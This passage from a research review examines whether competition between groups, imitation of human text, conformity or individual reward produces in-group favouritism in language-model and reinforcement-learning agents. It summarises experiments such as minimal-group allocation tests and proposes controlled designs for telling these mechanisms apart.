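Selfish strategies dominated in groups of 64, and welfare was poor in all three games. In groups of four, the Collective attitude remained common in the public goods and common pool games. Willis and colleagues attribute this to group selection, because small groups are more likely to consist entirely of Collective players. If half of all users are Collective, one in 16 random groups of four has only Collective players, but a group of 64 almost never does.

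Small groups only partly preserved the Collective attitude. Random mutation in this simulation changes attitudes equally often in both directions, so without selection about half the users would be Collective in the long run. The Collective share ended above half only in the common pool game with groups of four. In the public goods game, small groups slowed the loss of the Collective attitude but did not give it an advantage.

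Group selection may not be the whole explanation either. For unconditional altruism to evolve in the public goods game, half the variance would have to lie between groups, and random groups of four provide only a quarter. But many of the Collective strategies rely on reciprocity within the group, cooperating only if enough others did so in the previous round. A defector in a group of four can therefore lose its partners' cooperation, whereas one defector among 64 players makes little difference. The researchers also increased the games per generation from four to 16, which they say should average out the lucky groupings that group selection relies on, but the Collective share in the public goods game stayed at 40%.

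The labels also do not always match behaviour. In the common pool game with groups of four, 41% of users had Gemini with the Selfish attitude. Welfare still reached 91%, because Gemini's Selfish strategies manage the resource well in small groups.

None of this measures parochialism. Players are anonymous and the groups change from game to game, so a strategy can't favour a lasting set of insiders. A Selfish strategy that defects against everyone is not parochial, even if the group does very badly as a result.

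### Team rivalry without inheritance

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, studied competing teams. They based their experiment on the theory that repeated interaction and competition between groups sustain human cooperation only in combination. Six copies of a small open model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The prompts gave the payoffs as 5, 3, 1 and 0 and did not use the words "cooperate" and "defect".

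In the condition with repeated interaction only, everyone played everyone else, and the prompt told each agent to aim for the highest personal score. In the condition with group competition only, two teams of three played against each other, each agent aimed for the highest team score, and teammates never met. The third condition combined the two: agents played both teammates and opponents and aimed for high personal and team scores. The table gives the share of cooperative moves overall, with the share in first moves against new partners in brackets:

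| Model | Repeated interaction only | Group competition only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B | 22% (27%) | 23% (26%) | 32% (39%) |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% (29%) | 13% (29%) | 43% (43%) |
| Cogito 14B | 50% (61%) | 59% (71%) | 55% (65%) |

The combination produced the most cooperation in Qwen3 and Phi-4 but not in Cogito, which also showed a weaker understanding of the game when Tonini and Galke questioned it. Teammates never met in the condition with group competition only, so its overall cooperation rates of 23% for Qwen3, 13% for Phi-4 and 59% for Cogito measure cooperation between groups. In the combined condition, all three models cooperated more within their teams than between them. The gap was largest in Phi-4 and smallest in Cogito, although the paper charts these rates without giving exact figures.

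The instruction to maximise the team's score is enough to explain this apparent in-group favouritism. When two teammates play each other, they add 6 points to the team's total if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating with a teammate always raises the team's score. Against an opponent from the other team, defecting earns the agent's team more points in that round. An agent that followed the instruction would therefore favour its teammates, even if it had no general bias towards insiders.

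The rise in cooperation with new partners is also hard to interpret. The prompt hid a new partner's identity and team in the first round. In the combined condition, two of each agent's five partners were teammates, so an agent had some reason to cooperate in case the new partner was one. With group competition only, a new partner was always an opponent.

This experiment shows how existing models respond to group competition and a shared goal. It did not involve selection between groups, which would change which agents exist. The models' weights stayed fixed, winning teams left no copies, and losing teams did not disappear. Agents revised their plans during a tournament but passed nothing on to a new generation.

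### Inherited attitudes and competing groups

Inheritance and group competition occur together in simulations with simpler agents. In *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021) simulated groups that competed, exchanged migrants and punished free riders by withholding benefits. Half of all actions went unobserved, so punishment alone could not deter all free riding. Some agents helped make up for this by following the majority of their group even when it cost them. These conformists always remained a minority, and they raised cooperation most when they made up about 10% of the population.

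Conformity can strengthen group selection by making groups less alike. Suppose 40% of one group and 60% of another cooperate. Only 4% of the variance in cooperation then lies between the groups. If everyone adopts the majority behaviour in their own group, nobody in the first group cooperates and everyone in the second does, so all the variance lies between them. Odouard and colleagues asked whether conformists would persist and whether they would raise cooperation. They asked about behaviour within groups, not towards outsiders.

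The reverse is true of Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*: the inherited trait determines whom an agent helps, but there are no fixed groups to compete. Agents running on GPT-5-mini hunt, gather, share food, fight and reproduce in a simulated prehistoric society. Their prompts make some agents selfish and others kin-focused, caring only about relatives. Reciprocal agents care about those who show similar concern for others, and universal agents care about everyone. Children inherit their parents' type without mutation. Each run begins with two agents of each type, and the table counts the runs in which a type still had living members at step 80:

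| Setting | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plentiful food, visible types (8 runs) | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food (4 runs) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate (4 runs) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types (4 runs) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Kin-focused agents survived most often when food was plentiful. They accepted help from universal agents and spent their surplus on their own families, much as Hammond and Axelrod's ethnocentric agents took help from humanitarian neighbours. They died out every time in the two harsher settings, which had scarce food or less communication. Universal agents did best when no agent could see another's type, since agents that help everyone can't misjudge whom to help.

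Universal agents survived in 12 of the 20 runs and kin-focused agents in eight. With two founders of each type and so few runs, luck could explain much of that difference, but the results give no sign that selection always favours narrow loyalties. They also show only which of the attitudes prescribed by the prompts survive, because without mutation an impartial lineage cannot become parochial, however strong the selection.

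### The missing measurement

The experiments differ in what agents pass on and in whether groups compete:

| Experiment | What agents inherit | What selection favours | Do groups compete? | Treatment of outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Policy and reward networks | Individual score for policies, group score for shared reward networks | Only through their scores | Not measured |
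| Vallinder and Hughes | Written strategies | Wealth compared with the rest of the population | No | Not measured |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompts | Staying solvent and making a profit | No | Not measured, as agents never interact |
| Willis and colleagues, 2025 | Attitude | Total payoff | No | Not measured |
| Willis and colleagues, 2026 | Model and attitude | Payoff compared with a random user's | No lasting groups | Not measured |
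| Tonini and Galke | Nothing | Nothing | Yes | Measured, but the prompt gives a team goal |
| Odouard and colleagues | Simple behavioural rules | Individual fitness and group success | Yes | Not one of the study's questions |
| Zhou and colleagues | Moral type | Survival and reproduction | No fixed groups | Set by the prompt |

Selecting agents by their group's results can sustain cooperation within the group, as Wang and colleagues show for reinforcement learners. This is the best-supported part of the prediction. None of these experiments selects groups of learning agents or language models and then measures how they treat outsiders, so it remains untested whether such agents would cooperate only within their group.

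A direct test would divide language-model agents into several lasting groups that play a social dilemma among themselves. After each generation, the experimenter would replace the lowest-earning groups with new ones, using altered copies of the highest-earning groups' prompts. Outside the game, the experimenter would measure favouritism by having each agent divide money between an insider and an outsider, with none for itself, as Böhm and colleagues' participants did. Letting each agent pay to reduce an outsider's earnings would measure hostility.

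The prompts should not mention team scores or how selection works. For a similar reason, Pilgrim and colleagues kept the market's rules from their agents, so that changes in behaviour could not come from agents working out what the market rewarded.

The test also needs at least two comparison populations with the same groups and starting prompts. In one, the experimenter would select individuals by their own earnings, regardless of group. In the other, the experimenter would replace groups at random, which would show how much copying alone changes the trait. The experimenter must also test the agents before any selection, because *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) reports that language-model agents already favour their own group when only an arbitrary label defines it. The results would support the prediction if favouritism rose more under group selection than in either comparison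 population.

Cost is unlikely to prevent experiments on this question. One run of the ten-generation donor game cost $10.21 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $0.09 with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

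## Can group favouritism arise without competition between groups?

In-group favouritism would be good evidence of selection among groups only if nothing else produced it. Imitating human writing might produce it, because people write warmly about their own side. Individual reward might too, if a group marker helps an agent predict who will cooperate. Researchers have found agents trained in each way that treat people or other agents differently by group, although no groups competed to survive. It is still unclear whether this favouritism behaves like the inherited kind in evolutionary models.

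### Us and them in generated text

In the simplest test, a language model completes a sentence that begins with words such as "We are" or "They are". Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, gave such prompts to 77 models and found biases similar to people's, with warmer sentences about "us" and more hostile ones about "them". The paper's 2023 preprint covers 56 models and reports the pattern in almost all the base models but only some of the instruction-tuned ones. The base models matter most here because post-training can't have caused their bias.

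Hu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models on partisan writing increased the bias, and that filtering biased sentences out of the training text reduced it. This is better evidence for imitation than a resemblance between models and people. It supports the view in *Large language models act as if they are part of a group* (Savcisens, 2025) that the prejudices probably come from the training data.

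The researchers then examined two public collections of conversations between people and chatbots. According to Tech Policy Press' *New research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias*, the models' sentences about in-groups were 80% more likely to be positive, and their sentences about out-groups were 57% more likely to be negative. The figures for the users were 86% and 158%. The models were nearly as positive about in-groups as the users were, but much less hostile towards out-groups. Post-training may have removed some of the hostility. The models were replying to the users, so they may have continued a bias that the users introduced.

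Writing warmly about "us" is far from making a sacrifice to help someone. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) came slightly closer to studying such help by testing models' predictions of how strongly other people feel. The study gave each model an identity, such as "a white person", and a short account of an event, such as someone feeling sad after being turned down for jobs. The model predicted the strength of the emotion on a scale from 0 to 100. The study used 6,050 events and varied the race, nationality or religion of both the model's character and the person in the story.

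All four models predicted stronger emotions on average when the two identities matched. The average gap was 2.11 standard deviations for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.20 for Qwen2 7B, 0.77 for Mistral 7B and 0.13 for Llama 3.1 70B. These standard deviations describe the spread between pairs of identities, so they are hard to compare with effects in people. When Llama 3.1 8B was tested on race and ethnicity, one standard deviation was about 15 points, so its gap of 1.73 standard deviations was about 27 points out of 100.

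Some details suggest that the models drew on what people write about particular groups. In the nationality test, the smaller Llama predicted the weakest emotions when a Palestinian character judged an Israeli's feelings, and it gave low ratings when a Ukrainian judged a Russian's. A general preference for matching labels would not explain why those pairs stood out. Stricter instructions to stay in character widened the smaller Llama's nationality gap from 2.40 to as much as 3.78, but made the larger Llama rate people of other religions as feeling more than people of the character's own. All four models were instruction-tuned, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on text.

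### Arbitrary labels

Unlike nationalities and religions, invented group labels have no history for a model to recall. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, put 20 agents into two groups called Kappa and Tilon. On each turn, the program paired an agent with a random partner. The agent could compliment the partner, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise. Each action changed a trust score between 0 and 1 by a fixed amount, and the agents could see their scores on later turns. Lee tested six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using 20 runs of 500 turns per condition.

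When the labels were hidden, average trust in insiders and outsiders differed by less than 0.008 in every model. When the labels were visible, agents trusted insiders more than outsiders, by 0.014 (OLMo 2) to 0.100 (Qwen3). Qwen3's agents chose to cooperate with insiders 15.8 percentage points more often than with outsiders, and stayed neutral with insiders 30.1 points less often.

No model criticised or gossiped more when the labels were visible, so this was favouritism without open hostility, but it still left outsiders worse off. In Falcon 3, average trust in insiders was 0.67 whether or not agents could see the labels, but trust in outsiders fell to 0.62 when the labels were visible. The agents withheld help from outsiders rather than giving more to insiders.

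The size of these gaps isn't a good measure of how biased a single decision is, because the gaps built up over many turns. Compliments and cooperation raised trust on both sides, the trust scores went back into the prompts, and the gaps were still growing at turn 500. Lee reports effect sizes of 0.84 to 4.52, but these measure how consistent the result was across runs, so they aren't comparable with the human d of 0.32.

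Lee also limited each agent to two acts of cooperation or alliance offers in every ten of its turns. The gap in trust did not increase significantly in any model, and in Llama 3.1 it shrank from 0.033 to 0.009. The agents did not save their limited help for insiders, which they might have done if they cared about their group's success. However, the groups were not competing for anything, so this tested the effect of scarcity rather than rivalry.

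Lee left out base models because they can't reliably produce answers in the required format. Post-training could therefore have contributed to the favouritism, though Lee attributes it to human text. Refusals can also distort the results of such tests. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B refused 23.8% of allocations in one version of a minimal-group task when it had no persona, but only about 2% when it had an agreeable or a disagreeable one. If a model refuses most often when it would otherwise favour insiders, leaving out the refusals understates its favouritism.

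### What happens when giving has a cost

Outside the scarcity condition, Lee's agents gave up nothing by being kind. Chen (*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, 2026) notes the same weakness in other minimal-group tests of language models, including a second 2026 study by Lee in which agents made a single allocation. Chen tested how agents behave when they can keep the points for themselves. The experiments used 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small societies.

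A typical society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between an insider and an outsider, and a log recorded what it had given and received. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions. It had to give away all ten points in the costless version but could keep any number in the costly version. Chen measured favouritism as the insider's points minus the outsider's, so the score could range from −10 to 10.

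The label effect is the difference that visible labels make when agents have no history. The history effect is the further difference that the log makes when the labels are visible:

| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
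| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Twelve of the 15 OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points when giving was costless. Their median label effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when giving had a cost, and the history effect became the larger of the two, reaching roughly 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 models. The history effect also extended to strangers. GPT-4.1 mini's history raised its favouritism by about 3.5 points even when it was choosing between two newcomers it knew only by their labels.

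Part of this contrast arises because most models gave away less without a history, which limited how much they could favour anyone. They kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points without a history, and at most 2.8 with one. Suppose an agent keeps 7.75 points and gives the insider 2.25 when it has no history, but gives the insider all ten when it has one. This would reproduce GPT-5.6 Terra's costly figures, yet the insider would receive 100% of the agent's gifts both times. A history can therefore increase the gap in points by making an agent more generous, without making it more partial. The insider's share of the points given away would be a better measure of partiality.

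GPT-4.1 mini's history effect also depended on the prompt's wording. Rewriting the prompt as plain prose removed the effect, which fell from 3.77 to −0.10 points. In the nine stronger OpenAI models, the effect stayed above 2 points with all four wordings.

### Agents that follow what they have seen

Chen next replaced the real logs with scripted ones. Generosity can't explain these results, because it can make a gap larger or smaller but can't reverse it. In one script, each group favoured itself. In another, everyone split their points evenly, and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In the last column below, each group favoured itself, but the particular insider had been stingy to the agent and the particular outsider generous. Giving was costly and the labels were hidden during the final choice:

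| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
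| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

All 18 models favoured outsiders after seeing their own group do so. In live play, GPT-6 Astra had looked impartial, splitting the points five and five in 590 of 592 replies. But all its companions were copies of itself, so it had seen only even splits. Once its history contained favouritism, it joined in because of what others had done. Its favouritism was 4.96 when the history contained only other agents' choices and 0.23 when it contained only Astra's own.

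Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved in much the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 followed its group's generosity to outsiders but hardly followed the group's favouritism towards insiders, so it seems to have some resistance to partiality that Astra and Sonnet lack.

Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they observe, and that the label leads them to extend it to strangers. If so, conformity can maintain favouritism but can't start it, since an agent that has seen only even splits keeps splitting evenly. Something else has to cause favouritism in the first few rounds, and in most of the models the label alone does this. That initial response may well come from human text, but Chen didn't test its origin.

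Repaying individuals could explain some of what Chen calls conformity. When each group favours itself, the insider has usually been generous to the agent as well as to the group. The stingy insider in the last column separates repayment from conformity. In that case, the 11 stronger OpenAI models sided with the generous outsider, while the four smallest sided with the insider. Chen also hid the labels and gave familiar candidates new names. Favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, which suggests that much of the apparent group loyalty in unlabelled tests comes from remembering individuals. Strangers are a better test of conformity because the agent has no history with them to repay, though it might still expect them to behave like others with the same label.

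Chen's later experiments also found little sign that agents had a fixed attachment to their group. When two members of an agent's own group mistreated it for five rounds and the rest went along, favouritism towards uninvolved insiders collapsed in 12 of the 15 OpenAI models. The agents mostly kept 8 or 9 points for themselves instead of giving them to outsiders. A public reprimand of the offenders by the rest of the group did more to restore the agents' sense of belonging than an apology or the return of the points. Attacks by the other group had no consistent effect on favouritism.

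Agents rarely left a group that had treated them well. Eight of the OpenAI models turned down every free offer to join another group, even when that group was richer, and six more accepted at most 10% of offers. But after a scripted move to another group, 14 of the 15 models favoured strangers with their new label over strangers with their old one. An agent with lasting loyalty to its first group would have favoured strangers with the old label.

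### Humans and rival models as the other group

Whether language models favour their own group can depend on how the other group is labelled. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, 64 agents in two groups allocated points by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. Each column specified payoffs for two recipients, and moving towards one end helped one recipient at the other's expense. When both groups consisted of agents, those choosing between a member of their own group and an outsider favoured their own member in all three sets of payoffs. When the prompt described the other group as entirely human, choices returned to the middle.

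An agent that simply helped those who shared its label would have treated the human group as outsiders too. The researchers propose that the models absorbed favouritism from human data but also learned a norm of treating humans well, which suppresses that favouritism. Post-training is an obvious possible source of this norm, but the experiment doesn't show which stage of training produced either tendency.

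In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) found a similar exception for opinions. They asked 12 open models questions with one correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when nobody had a label. With arbitrary colour groups, the rate was 16.4% when the seven were in the model's own group and 4.2% when they were in a different one. The models followed a human majority 11.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate without labels.

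Soffer and colleagues point out that the models may have assumed that unlabelled participants were human. Asking the models to reason in writing also removed most of the group effects. It is worth testing whether written reasoning does the same in experiments with allocations, because a bias that disappears after a few sentences of reasoning is probably not a stable social disposition.

Developers increasingly combine models from several companies, which raises the question of whether models favour others from their own family. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had 9 to 25 agents from up to five open model families play two games. The agents had to agree on a leader in one game and on whom to remove each round in the other, until only a few were left. The whole group succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained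 by supporting its own family.

The researchers recorded which agents went on to adopt one another's votes and looked for clusters. They scored how well the clusters matched the labels, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 a perfect match:

| What agents saw | Choosing a leader | Removing members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No family labels | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family labels | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
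| Shuffled family labels | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

The agents sided with others that carried the same label, whether or not they were really the same model. They also divided when the labels were colours instead of model family names, so the favouritism didn't require the companies' reputations. On average, groups with labels used 55% more tokens, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

These factions could have formed without loyalty. The candidates were otherwise almost interchangeable, so the agents needed a way to agree on one, and they could use a shared label to do so. If agents with different labels settle on different candidates, the group splits even though no agent prefers insiders for their own sake. Del Giudice and colleagues show that visible labels cause the split, but their games don't show whether the agents preferred insiders or were using a bad method of coordinating.

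### Reward learners that judge partners by colour

Individual reward can produce group bias in agents never trained on human text. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained agents in a game in which six players pair up to row boats across a river and collect apples. Paddling is fast if both partners do it, but a player who paddles alone loses reward. Each player is purple or teal and wears a badge that identifies it for the length of one game. Agents can therefore choose partners by colour or by remembering how each player rowed.

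Each learner trained with a fixed community of 20 simpler agents, half of which cooperated by paddling. The researchers varied how well colour predicted cooperation. Suppose nine of the ten purple agents cooperate but only one of the ten teal agents does. In a simplified version of the game, two cooperators get 3 points each and a lone cooperator gets 0. A learner that cooperates can then expect 2.7 points with a random purple partner and 0.3 with a random teal one, so it earns more by choosing purple even if it has no inherent preference for either colour.

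Watching individuals earns a learner even more points. If colour doesn't predict who cooperates and half of all partners cooperate, a learner that always cooperates and never checks can expect 12 points over eight races, while one that watches everybody during the first race and then rows only with known cooperators can expect 22.5.

The real learners did not get that far. The researchers tested them in new communities where colour predicted nothing, and the learners from biased communities still chose largely by colour. Memory helped a little. On an index where random choice gives scores between about −10 and 10, and choosing only by colour gives 28 to 48, the average results were:

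| Learner | Races per game | First race | Last race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without memory | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| With memory | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| Without memory | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| With memory | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

This is discrimination by group but not, strictly, in-group favouritism, because a purple learner has just as much reason to prefer teal partners if teal agents are the ones that cooperate. Learners come to favour their own group only when insiders are the better partners, for example because they share a convention or return favours mainly to one another.

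*Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* reports a related effect of familiarity. Its reward learners started with no knowledge and developed biases about colours as they learned to associate particular visual patterns with reward. Enough good experiences with the other colour could overcome the bias, but the agents took longer to unlearn it than to acquire it.

Language models can also form such biases during a task. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, models that assigned tasks to members of different groups explored too little, so a few early results shaped their view of a whole group. Their allocations were less fair than people's, and newer and larger models did worse. Rewarding exploration reduced the bias most reliably. Copying human stereotypes can't explain a bias that a model forms from its own experience, although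 the model may have learned from human text to generalise so quickly.

### Reputation rules that depend on the group

A learner can also favour insiders because its reputation depends on whom it helps. In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) simulated a majority of 45 agents and a minority of five. A donor could give up 1 point to give a recipient 10. Each agent used Q-learning to estimate the value of helping, with separate estimates for insiders and outsiders and for recipients with good and bad reputations.

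The researchers supplied the rule that set reputations. Under "stern judging", an agent earns a good reputation by helping good recipients or refusing bad ones, and a bad one by doing the reverse. When this rule applied to everyone, the learners reached high levels of cooperation and the two groups earned similar amounts. In another version, stern judging applied only within groups. Between groups, a simpler rule treated helping as always good and refusing as always bad. Fair cooperation was still possible, but populations often ended up in a state where only the majority group benefited.

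This state is especially damaging for the minority because the groups differ so much in size. If agents meet at random and all follow the same policy of helping only insiders, a majority agent meets a possible helper in 44 of every 49 encounters (90%), while a minority agent does so in four of 49 (8%).

No groups competed, and each agent learned only from its own payoffs. But the favouritism also depended on the reputation rule, into which the researchers had written the distinction between insiders and outsiders. Individual learners can therefore adopt and sustain a group bias that their institutions encourage. Competition between groups is one possible source of such institutions.

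### Telling the explanations apart

A preference for insiders could therefore be a response to labels copied from text, a prediction about partners, conformity to one's group or an inherited trait that group selection favoured. These mechanisms should react differently when an experimenter changes the situation:

| Change | Copied label response | Learned prediction | Conformity | Inherited rule of helping one's own label |
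| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Giving becomes costly and anonymous | Depends on how people write about such choices | Disappears if partners cannot return the help | Continues if others have paid the cost | Continues, at costs like those under which it evolved |
| An individual's record contradicts the label | May continue | Reverses when the record is clear enough | Depends on whether the agent follows the group or the individual | Continues |
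| The agent's group starts favouring outsiders | Changes little | Reverses only if outsiders become better partners | Reverses | Changes little |
| Labels stop predicting reward and training continues | Fades if favouring insiders now loses reward | Fades | Continues while others still do it, unless it loses reward | Continues until selection or further training removes it |

An agent that uses group membership only to predict who will cooperate should change its preference quickly once it sees how individuals behave. Suppose it believes that 90% of insiders and 10% of outsiders are cooperators, and that cooperators cooperate 95% of the time and defectors 5%. If it then sees one insider defect and one outsider cooperate, the probability that the insider is a cooperator falls from 90% to 32% by Bayes' rule, and the outsider's rises from 10% to 68%, so the agent should now prefer the outsider.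 Chen's stronger models responded to individual records in roughly this way, although they had seen ten rounds of evidence, while the smallest models kept favouring insiders.

Reversing the norm is the best way to detect conformity, but the script has to rule out other reasons for helping outsiders. In a cleaner version, the agent would watch its own group help outsiders who never give the agent anything. An agent that conforms would help the outsiders too, but one that repays favours or predicts good partners would have no reason to.

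Favouritism that persists may be only a habit, such as the boat-race learners' choice by colour, which can outlast the reward that produced it. The experimenter has to keep training with uninformative labels long enough for such a habit to be unlearned, which can be slow. For language-model agents, clearing the log is a quicker test. It should remove favouritism that comes from conformity but not a label response stored in the weights.

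Even a full set of such tests would show how an agent's favouritism works now, but not what produced it. Selection among groups might favour conformists, as it sometimes did in the simulations by Odouard and colleagues, or agents that are good at predicting their partners. A conformist produced by competition between groups could therefore pass every test for conformity. To determine whether selection among groups played a part, researchers need control populations or a known training history.

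Neither Lee nor Chen tested base models on allocations, so the most direct test of imitation has yet to be done. An experimenter could avoid the problem with answer formats by describing Chen's costly choice in ordinary prose and measuring the probability that the model assigns to each division of the points.
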